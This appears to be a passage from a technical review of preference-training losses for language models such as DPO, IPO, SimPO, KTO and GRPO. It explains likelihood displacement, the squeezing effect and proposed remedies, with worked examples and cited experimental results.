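The paper calls γ a target reward margin, but γ does not cap the margin, because the loss keeps falling after the margin exceeds it. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increases the loss from 0.313 to 0.693 at a margin of 1, and from 0.049 to 0.127 at a margin of 3. The margin must therefore be larger before the gradient becomes small.

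Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) has a contrast term with a cap. The term is a hinge loss that stops increasing the difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses once it reaches γ. A separate term keeps raising the probability of the chosen response. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts SLiC in a common framework with the other losses.

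| Method | Loss | Pressure on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βh) | Fades but never stops |
| IPO | (h − 1/(2β))² | Stops at h = 1/(2β) and reverses beyond it |
| SimPO | −log σ(m − γ) | Fades once m passes γ but never stops |
| SLiC | max(0, γ − m) − λ log π(chosen) | Contrast term stops at γ |

If A and B have the same length, the contrast part of each of these losses is the same for P and Q, because A is four times as likely as B under both. Only SLiC's extra term differs, because −log π(A) is 0.45 for P and 2.53 for Q.

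### Evidence that pairwise training helps

Despite these problems, contrast objectives have done well in experiments. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and asked GPT-4 to compare its summaries with human-written ones. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries about 61% of the time and those of a model trained with RLHF 57% of the time. Training only to imitate the chosen summaries did not significantly improve the starting model. But DPO also learned from the rejected summaries, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of subtracting two scores from the benefit of seeing bad examples.

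Gorbatovski and colleagues come closer, because every loss they compare uses both responses. They started from the same fine-tuned Llama models, used the same preference data, and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss. Four of the losses are pairwise: DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, which compares the odds π/(1 − π) of the two responses. They class the other four as pointwise. On two benchmarks in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's, the win rates, in percent, were:

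| | Pairwise losses | Pointwise losses |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 26.8–28.3 | 20.8–23.2 |
| 8B model, ArenaHard | 19.0–21.5 | 13.5–17.3 |
| 3B model, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 10.6–11.4 | 10.3–10.6 |
| 3B model, ArenaHard | 6.4–6.8 | 4.8–6.0 |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the differences were within the margin of error, and a pointwise loss did best on a summarization task. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to exploit comparisons. In their toy ranking problem, too, the pairwise advantage appeared only as the networks grew.

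The two groups differ in more than whether they compare responses. Cal-DPO, one of the pointwise losses, combines a DPO-style contrast with targets for the individual scores. The cleanest test is ORPO against ASFT, which uses the same log-odds but doesn't subtract one from the other. On the larger model, ORPO led by 7.4 points on both benchmarks, which is good evidence that the subtraction itself helps, at least for this model and dataset.

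Differences within the pairwise group were small. IPO, which has a finite margin, scored 28.2 on AlpacaEval 2, against 26.8 for DPO and 27.7 for SimPO, with standard errors of about 0.8. With tuned settings, then, an unbounded margin seems to do little harm to the quality of ordinary answers. Leaving the level free can't have done too much damage either, because the judge compared the models' actual responses, and a model that had drifted towards bad ones would have lost. Still, these are win rates for helpful answers from fairly small models, and they don't measure behaviour on rare or dangerous prompts.

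A second experiment tests the choice of loss in a reward model. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studies models that score each step of a mathematical solution. Such models accept many plausible but incorrect steps, partly because most steps in the training data are correct (73% in one widely used dataset). The team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same set of correct and incorrect steps, once with a pointwise loss and once with a pairwise loss. The pointwise loss pushed the scores of correct steps towards 1 and those of incorrect steps towards 0, while the pairwise loss trained the model to score the correct step above the incorrect one.

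The model accepted 69.3% of incorrect steps before this training, 67.3% after pointwise training and 61.8% after pairwise training. Agrawal and colleagues explain the difference with an example in which a correct step scores 0.85 and a nearly identical incorrect step scores 0.80. The pointwise loss treats 0.80 as a large error and pushes it hard towards zero, which can also suppress the valid reasoning that the two steps share. The correct step already scores higher, so the pairwise loss only has to widen the gap.

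Because the model and data are the same, the loss must have caused the difference. But a false-positive rate depends on where the scores lie relative to a fixed threshold, and the pairwise loss doesn't control that. Lowering every score by the same amount would reduce false positives without improving the ranking, and the model would reject more correct steps. In another pairwise run, where false positives fell to 61.1%, the share of correct steps that the model rejected rose from 4.3% to 7.1%.

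The benchmark's overall score also rose in that run, from 65.5 to 67.0, which suggests a real improvement as well as stricter scores. Agrawal and colleagues prove that pairwise training gives no more false positives than pointwise training at any given rate of accepting correct steps. However, their proof assumes that, compared with pointwise training, pairwise training raises the score of every correct step and lowers the score of every incorrect step by the same amount. They base this assumption on plots of the scores, but the pairwise loss doesn't guarantee anything about either score on its own.

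## Why preferred answers can become less likely

By the end of training, the chosen responses can have a lower average log-probability than they had at the start, even though the preference loss has improved. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to other responses. Displacement is benign if those are just as good, such as the same answer in different words, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as an answer with the opposite meaning.

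A mathematics problem has few correct answers, so shifting probability away from the preferred one almost always does harm. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to worsen performance on mathematics and reasoning.

### How the two log-probabilities move

Both responses' probabilities depend on the same network weights, so an update aimed at one response also affects the other. Let g_c be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, which is the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest, and let g_r be the gradient for the rejected response. Chen and colleagues write the update for one pair as d_c g_c − d_r g_r, where the loss determines the two positive numbers d_c and d_r. Under gradient flow, which treats training as continuous movement, the log-probabilities change at these rates:

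chosen: d_c ‖g_c‖² − d_r (g_c · g_r)

rejected: d_c (g_c · g_r) − d_r ‖g_r‖²

Here ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient, and g_c · g_r is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. In the first line, the push towards the chosen response raises its log-probability. The push against the rejected response lowers the chosen response's log-probability if the two gradients point in similar directions, which Chen and colleagues find they typically do.

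DPO gives equal weight to raising the chosen log-probability and lowering the rejected one, so take d_c = d_r = 1. If the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 2, and the cosine between them is 0.8, then g_c · g_r = 1.6. The chosen log-probability changes at a rate of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the rejected one at 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. The margin therefore grows at a rate of 1.8, and the loss improves even though the chosen response becomes less likely.

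Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this coupling gradient entanglement. With equal weights the margin grows at the rate ‖g_c − g_r‖², which is never negative. But the chosen response becomes more likely only if g_c · g_r is smaller than ‖g_c‖², and the rejected response becomes less likely only if it is smaller than ‖g_r‖². Other lengths and angles therefore give different results:

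| Length of g_c | Length of g_r | Cosine | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −2.4 | +1.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | +2.4 | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | +0.4 | −3.4 | +3.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

In the second row both responses become more likely, which is a problem if the rejected one is dangerous. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on human preferences between summaries, both log-probabilities tended to rise in Mistral 7B and to fall in Llama-3 8B, while the margin grew in each. They often found that the rejected gradient was longer, which favours a joint fall. They also prove, for simplified models, that g_c · g_r increases as the two responses share more tokens.

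Like DPO, IPO gives equal weight to raising the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one. For a single pair, gradient flow on the two losses therefore moves the model along the same path at different speeds. IPO's finite margin only determines where on that path the model stops.

### Training on a single token

Razin and colleagues tested displacement in the simplest setting they could. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it, and the answer was a single token such as Yes, No or Never. After a short round of fine-tuning on such answers, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on one prompt and one pair of answers. They repeated this with ten prompts and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose, so unstable training can't explain the results. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during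 training, averaged over runs:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes; other spellings of no |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah; other spellings of no |
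| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never; other spellings of sure |

The largest drop in probability was harmless. Llama-3-8B almost stopped answering "Yes", but the probability moved to tokens such as lowercase "yes", which is a separate token in the vocabulary.

OLMo-1B gave a worse result when trained to prefer No over Never. After five steps, the probability of Yes had risen by an average of 0.40, and its increase was among the three largest in all eight stable runs. By step 25, two other spellings of no had gained a combined 0.99, leaving almost no probability for Yes. The catastrophic displacement was temporary in this case, but stopping after five steps would have produced a model much more likely to answer Yes.

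Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, competition between many training examples, or the fine-tuning that comes before DPO. But displacement occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single example, so neither limited capacity nor competition between examples is necessary for it. It also occurred in models trained without the earlier fine-tuning.

The team repeated the experiment with IPO. OLMo-1B's probability of No fell from 0.88 to 0.01, and by step 25 Yes had gained 0.50 on average. Llama-3-8B's probability of Sure fell from 0.91 to 0.66 when the rejected token was Yes, but its probability of Yes fell only from 0.99 to 0.95 when the rejected token was No. So a cap on the margin doesn't prevent displacement. This cap was loose because the team set β to 0.01, which puts the best h at 50. With higher values of β, the log-probabilities hardly changed.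 A tight cap can limit displacement by stopping training early, but it also limits how much the model learns from the pair.

### Why probability can go to the opposite answer

Razin and colleagues explain these results by the geometry of the model's last layer. The network turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token z in the vocabulary also has a vector W_z, its unembedding. The dot product W_z · h is the token's logit, a raw score. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

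Training widens the gap between the chosen and rejected logits, (W_c − W_r) · h, by moving h in the direction W_c − W_r. This changes the logit of every other token z in proportion to W_z · (W_c − W_r). Tokens whose vectors point in the same direction as W_c − W_r gain the most, whether or not they resemble the chosen token.

For illustration, suppose each vector is a single number that measures how strongly a token negates: 1 for No, 2 for Never and −1 for Yes. With No as the chosen token and Never as the rejected one, the difference is 1 − 2 = −1, which points away from negation. Moving h by half this difference has the following effect:

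| Token | Vector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 1 | 60% | 41% |
| Never (rejected) | 2 | 10% | 4% |
| Yes | −1 | 30% | 55% |

The odds of No against Never improve from 6 to 9.9, but Yes is now the most likely answer. Training also changes the unembeddings, which directly raises the chosen token's logit, so displacement occurs only if the other effects outweigh this one. In the real models, which have many dimensions, the part of W_c − W_r perpendicular to W_c was longer than the part along it for every pair in the results table. A large perpendicular part can make unrelated or opposite tokens more likely.

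### Measuring how similar two responses are

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every token matter too. Razin and colleagues add them up over the chosen response to get H_c and over the rejected response to get H_r. Their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖²

The CHES score has the same form as the gradient condition, in which the chosen response loses probability when g_c · g_r exceeds ‖g_c‖². If the chosen response's vector has length 1, the rejected response's has length 2, and their cosine is 0.8, the score is 0.6. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability, and computing it takes one pass over the data without any training. CHES simplifies the theory, which weights each pair of embeddings by a coefficient that can be negative. It sets every coefficient to one, although on average only about 69% were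 positive in the models and datasets tested.

Despite this simplification, the CHES score predicts displacement well. The team took groups of 512 pairs at five levels of the score from a standard preference dataset and trained a separate model on each group. The chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. Two simpler measures failed to predict displacement: edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) and the similarity of the two final embeddings.

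Pairs with high CHES scores often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one. Nearly all dot products between embeddings are positive in current models, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. When Razin and colleagues used CHES to filter data, they divided by the lengths of the responses to avoid selecting pairs by length.

### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

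Razin and colleagues also found displacement in a realistic safety task. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and trained them to refuse more, with no attempt to keep them helpful. For about 370 unsafe requests, each model generated two answers, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal counted as better than a non-refusal, and two answers of the same type were ranked by their reward model scores.

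After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both rates fell similarly on requests held out from training. Because the models were already cautious, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of the other, much as in the experiment with No and Never. Compliant answers became more likely as a result.

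Other runs support this explanation. Training on pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer, all written by other models, caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals. That run used a learning rate five times lower, but filtering the original pairs by CHES score also prevented the drop at the original learning rate. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset.

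The team chose the highest learning rate at which training was stable, which may have made the effect larger. They don't claim that the effect always occurs, and they note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, where displacement may usually be benign.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, concentrate on where the lost probability goes. Suppose a training step only pushes down the rejected token. With softmax, this step raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains most. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. The following example uses four tokens and a step of size 1 on the logits:

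| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing D down and B up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 82.3% | 57.1% |
| B (chosen) | 15% | 10.2% | 33.3% |
| C | 10% | 6.4% | 8.2% |
| D (rejected) | 5% | 1.1% | 1.5% |

Pushing D down lowers its probability by about 4 percentage points, but A gains 12 because B and C lose probability too. Ren and Sutherland prove that, in simple classifiers, the most likely token other than the rejected one always gains probability. The remaining tokens tend to lose more when the rejected token was already unlikely.

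They looked for this effect in models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, every type of response they tracked became less likely, including the chosen responses, the rejected responses and paraphrases of both. To find where the probability had gone, they measured the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen responses. The log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. These tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and concentrating probability on them may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

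To test the mechanism, Ren and Sutherland first fine-tuned a model on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. Other responses lost probability more slowly during DPO. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with an ordinary one, with ChatGPT as the judge. After four epochs of DPO on both models, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

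But the squeezing effect can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also pushes the chosen token up. In the last column of the table, this raises B from 15% to 33%. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token never loses probability in this setting, where the hidden embedding is fixed and only the last layer changes. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect becomes more complicated when both pushes act on long responses. The chosen and rejected tokens then follow different text, so the two pushes may not offset each other as neatly as they do here.

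### Where the explanations agree and differ

All three explanations attribute the preferred answer's fall in probability to the push against the rejected response. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement as one phenomenon. But the explanations differ on where the probability goes. Under squeezing, it goes mainly to tokens that were already likely, while in the geometric account it goes mainly to tokens whose vectors align with W_c − W_r.

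Razin and colleagues emphasize the danger of pairs whose two responses are too similar, while Ren and Sutherland emphasize pairs whose rejected response is already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, likewise attributes the problem to rejected answers that are too easy to tell apart from good ones.

Under the gradient equations with equal weights, the chosen response loses probability when the cosine between its gradient, g_c, and the rejected response's gradient, g_r, exceeds ‖g_c‖ / ‖g_r‖, which is 0.5 in the worked example. Similar responses tend to have a higher cosine. An unlikely rejected response tends to lower the threshold because its gradient is longer: a token's log-probability is more sensitive to the logits when its probability is low. The equations cover only the two responses in the pair, so they can't be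 used to predict which other responses gain probability.

The two views also differ on whether training on the model's own answers helps. Ren and Sutherland expect it to, because a model rarely generates answers to which it assigns very low probability. But in the refusal experiment, the models had generated both answers, and displacement was severe.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) analyzes which policies are optimal, regardless of how training reaches them. It proves that the penalty for leaving the reference model must meet a certain condition to prevent displacement, but it doesn't prove that meeting the condition is enough. Displacement may therefore come partly from the objective as well as from the path that training takes.

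### A larger margin with weaker reasoning

If the margin says little about either probability, it may also be a poor guide to what a model can do. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run started from the same base model and lasted 200 steps. Pollanen then scored the models on short test questions by comparing the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, so that a positive score means the model favours the correct one. Some results for Mistral-7B were:

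| β | Preference margin | Logic score | Negation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.4 | −0.40 | +4.25 |
| 0.008 | 7.3 | +0.16 | +3.61 |
| 0.012 | 4.5 | +0.15 | +3.67 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | −0.44 | +2.47 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | −0.38 | +2.02 |

The model with the largest preference margin (β = 0.1) had the lowest negation score of all 13 and a negative logic score. The correlation between the margin and the logic score was −0.91 for LLaMA-2-7B but +0.27 for Mistral-7B, so the relationship depends on the model.

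The logic score is based on only three questions. At β = 0.01, Mistral-7B's average of +0.04 came from scores of +2.38, −0.62 and −1.62. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a much larger set of school mathematics problems, peaked at β = 0.02, where the logic score was −0.02. The study is therefore good evidence that the margin can be misleading, but it tells us little about reasoning in general.

Pollanen describes a larger β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, whereas in DPO's derivation a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. Both can be true at different stages of training. The gradient at the first step is proportional to β, so a larger β moves the model further in a short run of plain gradient descent. It restrains the model only once the margin has grown.

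Pollanen also found that lowering β partway through training did not undo the damage. Models trained at β = 0.02 and then at 0.01 had an average logic score of −0.12 over five runs, compared with +0.29 for models trained only at 0.01. But the first group trained for twice as many steps, which could account for some of the difference.

### Images and reinforcement learning

*ACPO* (2026) reports likelihood displacement in models that process images and text. Under DPO, the chosen responses' score relative to the reference model rose and then fell to about +2, while the rejected responses' score fell to −25. A score of +2 means the chosen responses were still more likely than at the start of training, so this result doesn't meet Razin and colleagues' definition of displacement.

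A related effect occurs in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method widely used to train reasoning models. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer receives a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. GRPO computes each answer's weight by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves these weights unchanged, so GRPO also optimizes a contrast within the group.

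Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how a single GRPO update changed the log-probability of correct answers to mathematics questions. They tested models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and restarted from the same weights for each question. The log-probability of correct answers rose only slightly on many questions and fell on some. When they removed the part of the update that penalized incorrect answers, the gains were often several times larger.

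The questions with the smallest gains tended to have incorrect answers that were nearly right, or that reached the right result in the wrong format. GRPO penalizes every token of such an answer equally, including the correct reasoning it shares with the correct answers. Yet removing the penalty lowered one model's average performance by 1.3%, so penalizing wrong answers is useful overall.

The effect can build up when a model uses tools over several turns. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine. The likelihood of correct responses stayed level at first, then declined slowly between about steps 60 and 120. The reward kept rising during the decline, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the problem. The likelihood then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training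 collapsed. Between steps 120 and 140, a single update made the correct responses less likely on more than half of the questions examined.

By step 140, about 60% of the incorrect responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response. The penalty for the wrong final answer also applied to that search, and the model eventually began writing nonsense in its place. Adding a penalty for falls in likelihood stabilized training, which supports the view that displacement contributed to the collapse. The language models in all these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how often displacement harms the largest current models.

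## Fixing the level in preference training

Fixes for likelihood displacement change the loss, the relative weight of the two responses, or the training pairs. Several add an anchor, which penalizes making the chosen response less likely.

### Adding a likelihood term

Let s_c and s_r be DPO's scores, β log(π / π_ref), for the chosen and rejected responses. DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024), adds a penalty when s_c is negative. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives its loss as

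L = −log σ( s_c − s_r − λ max(0, −s_c) )

This loss is the same as DPO's while the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model. Below that level, a further fall in s_c raises the loss unless s_r falls more than 1 + λ times as far. Pal and colleagues used λ from 5 to 500, according to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024).

In the earlier example, policy P gives the preferred answer, A, a probability of 64% and policy Q gives it 8%, compared with 50% before training. DPO assigns both policies the same loss, 0.650. With λ = 5, P's loss doesn't change but Q's rises to 1.191.

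However, the margin is still unbounded and can outweigh this anchor. As *Rethinking DPO* points out, the loss is lowest when the rejected response has zero probability, whatever positive probability the chosen one has. If Q moved B's last 2% to C, Q's loss would approach zero even though A stayed at 8%.

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) drops the reference model and adds the loss from supervised fine-tuning:

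L = −log σ(βm) − λ log π(chosen)

Here m is the plain difference between the two log-probabilities. The second term is a target objective, like the extra term in SLiC, and it keeps raising the chosen response's probability however high it already is. This helps only if the chosen responses are worth imitating. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues) points out that about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, come from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to make those responses more likely could make it worse.

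### Weighting the two responses differently

Another approach is to weaken the push against the rejected response. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply its score by a factor f between 0 and 1:

L = −log σ( s_c − f s_r )

In the earlier gradient example, with lengths of 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8, DPO changed the chosen log-probability at a rate of −0.6 and the rejected one at −2.4. With f = 0.5, the chosen rate is 1 − 0.5 × 1.6 = +0.2 and the rejected rate is 1.6 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.4. The chosen response now becomes more likely, but the margin grows at 0.6 instead of 1.8.

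Yang and colleagues prove that a single training step involves this trade-off whenever g_c · g_r is positive but smaller than ‖g_r‖². With Llama-3 8B on UltraFeedback, lowering f would help the chosen response on 71.4% of pairs and reduce the margin on 81.7%. They recommend keeping f close to 1 to preserve most of the margin, and their models did better than DPO-trained models on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. In the gradient example, though, setting f to 0.9 only reduces the chosen response's fall from 0.6 to 0.44, and f must drop to 0.625 to stop it.

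Chen and colleagues calculate from the gradients how much weight to put on raising the chosen log-probability (d_c) relative to lowering the rejected one (d_r). The chosen response holds or rises if d_c / d_r is at least the cosine times ‖g_r‖ / ‖g_c‖, which is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 here. The rejected response holds or falls if d_c / d_r is at most ‖g_r‖ / ‖g_c‖ divided by the cosine, which is 2 / 0.8 = 2.5. With d_r fixed at 1, the rates are:

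| d_c / d_r | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.6 | −2.4 | +1.8 |
| 1.6 | 0 | −1.44 | +1.44 |
| 2 | +0.4 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| 2.5 | +0.9 | 0 | +0.9 |
| 3 | +1.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

The same band helps explain the other losses. DPO-Shift's ratio is 1/f, which is 2 when f = 0.5. DPOP's ratio is 1 + λ when the chosen response is below its starting level. With the λ values Pal and colleagues used, that is at least 6, so in this example both responses would become more likely until the chosen one returned to its starting level. CPO's ratio increases with the margin, from 2 at a margin of 0 to 2.9 at a margin of 10 when β = 0.1 and λ = 0.05. Chen and colleagues found that CPO often reached or exceeded the top of the band, and that both responses then became more likely.

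Their own method, reward calibration, rescales the two gradients to bring the ratio to ‖g_r‖ / ‖g_c‖, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. It estimates the gradients' lengths from the model's last layers and smooths the estimates over training steps. The method adds about 0.4 hours to an 11-hour run with Mistral-7B.

Across six benchmarks, calibration raised the average score of Mistral-7B trained with DPO from 24.3 to 36.4. But SimPO reached 36.4 without calibration, so the uncalibrated DPO run had done unusually badly. On three of the benchmarks, the uncalibrated DPO model had exactly the same scores as another model that failed every mathematics question. The 12-point gain therefore reflects the rescue of a failed run, or perhaps a fault in the evaluation, more than the effect of calibration on ordinary DPO training. With Qwen2.5-7B, calibration raised DPO's average by only 0.5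 points, from 44.8 to 45.3, and the changes for six other losses ranged from −0.05 to +1.33.

Calibration changes the updates but not the value of the loss, so P and Q still have equal losses. It makes a policy like Q harder to reach but doesn't rule it out. When the two gradients are closely aligned, calibration works only within a narrow band. With a cosine of 0.95, the band in the example shrinks to between 1.9 and 2.1.

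### Separate losses and finite targets

Some methods give up the subtraction and score good and bad responses separately. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs no pairs, only responses labelled good or bad. D’Oosterlinck and colleagues write a version for pairs as

L = −σ( s_c − β KL ) − σ( β KL − s_r )

The loss uses the KL divergence from the reference model as its anchor. Because this divergence is never negative, the loss pushes the probability of the chosen response above its starting value. The probability of the rejected response can end up above or below where it started.

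Density-ratio methods work with the log-ratio z = log(π / π_ref). One of them, DIL-BCE, treats z as the output of a classifier that should be high for chosen responses and low for rejected ones:

L = log(1 + exp(−z_c)) + log(1 + exp(z_r))

The weights d_c and d_r are now σ(−z_c) and σ(z_r). Both are 0.5 at the start, so the ratio d_c/d_r is 1, as in DPO. If z_r falls to −1 while z_c stays at 0, the ratio rises to 1.9, within the example's band. This fits Chen and colleagues' observation that the chosen response's probability often stops falling after an initial period.

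All these changes to the loss distinguish P from Q, at least with the settings shown here (β = 0.1 where it applies):

| Loss | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| DPOP, λ = 5 | 0.650 | 1.191 |
| CPO, λ = 0.05 | 0.649 | 0.753 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 0.665 | 0.717 |
| DIL-BCE | 1.005 | 2.046 |

Separating the terms doesn't guarantee stable training. The model that failed every mathematics question had been trained with DDRO, another density-ratio method. Separating them may also reduce quality, since Gorbatovski and colleagues found that pairwise losses performed better than pointwise ones on an 8-billion-parameter model.

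Other repairs set a finite target or change how the loss treats the reference model. The listwise loss that Wang and colleagues use for image generators has a finite best score for every image in a group. Suppose a reward model's scores for three images convert to shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Subtracting the average share of 1/3 gives weights of 0.267, −0.033 and −0.233. With λ = 1, the best scores are 0.4, −0.05 and −0.35, so the second image's score barely changes, whereas a pairwise loss that compared it only with the first image would keep pushing its score down.

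This method needs numerical rewards. Wang and colleagues also trained with less information and scored the resulting images with a separate reward model. On one set of prompts, the average score was 0.81 when training used full rewards, 0.78 when it used only the identity of the best image, and 0.58 when it used only the ranking. The training scores in each group still sum to zero, so training makes the best image in a uniformly bad group more likely.

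*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to DPO's implicit reward not being normalized, so the loss doesn't fully account for responses outside the data. It adds a regularization term that mainly corrects unlikely tokens. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* replaces the KL penalty in the objective from which DPO is derived. To resist displacement, the new penalty must be smallest where π / π_ref is 1 or more. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, reduced displacement and matched DPO on standard benchmarks, though most of the tests used one model and one dataset.

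### Dissimilar pairs and minimal edits

Changing the data can work without changing the loss. In the experiment where training to refuse reduced refusals, Razin and colleagues compared adding a supervised term to DPO with keeping only the 5% of pairs that had the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Both prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised the refusal rate more.

However, keeping only 5% of this dataset leaves about 18 pairs. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when the team kept more. Most of the pairs with high scores contained two refusals or two compliant answers, so the filter may have worked partly by selecting pairs that contrasted refusing with complying.

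Other researchers argue for keeping difficult pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* suggests that these pairs can carry useful information even when training with a margin loss makes poor use of it. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) tests MixDPO, which keeps such pairs and introduces them through a curriculum. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, MixDPO did better than DPOP and DPO with a supervised term.

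D'Oosterlinck and colleagues go further with CLAIR, a method that deliberately makes the pairs similar. The rejected response is the model's own answer, and the chosen response is GPT-4-turbo's revision of that answer, which improves clarity, correctness and engagement with as few changes as possible. For comparison, they also built pairs whose chosen responses were fresh answers from GPT-4-turbo. These differ from the rejected responses in more ways that are unrelated to quality.

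They combined these data with two anchored losses:

APO-zero: L = −σ(s_c) + σ(s_r)

APO-down: L = σ(s_c) − σ(s_c − s_r)

APO-zero raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. Its loss equals the paired KTO loss without the KL terms, up to a constant. APO-down lowers both probabilities but lowers the rejected response's more, which makes sense if the model already writes better answers than the chosen ones. If the chosen answer deserves 8 out of 10, the rejected one 6 and the model's usual answer 9, raising the chosen answer's probability could make the model worse.

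The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 32,000 prompts with each combination of data and loss. The table shows the change from its original score of 41.45% on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Each figure is in percentage points and comes from the best of 18 checkpoints:

| Source of pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | Imitate chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal revisions (CLAIR) | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 | +0.95 |
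| Fresh GPT-4-turbo answers preferred | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 | +2.45 |
| Model's own answers, judged by GPT-4-turbo | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 | +0.65 |
| Other models' answers, mostly weaker | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 | −1.95 |

The first two rows give good evidence of a confounded contrast. With APO-zero, minimal revisions beat fresh answers by more than nine points. The likelihoods looked very similar during training on the two datasets, so monitoring them would not have revealed the problem. An anchor fixes the level but doesn't indicate which difference within a pair matters.

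The choice of anchor matters too. APO-down did best on answers from mostly weaker models, as expected, but it did harm when the revisions were better than the model's own answers. Picking the right anchor therefore requires knowing roughly how good the chosen responses are relative to the model's own, and preference comparisons alone don't show this.

The size of the gain is less certain than it appears from the best checkpoints. Averaged over all 18 checkpoints, APO-zero gained 2.93 points after training on the minimal revisions, while DPO lost 1.68. On a later version of the benchmark with different questions, their best gains were much closer, at 5.95 points for APO-zero and 5.05 for DPO.

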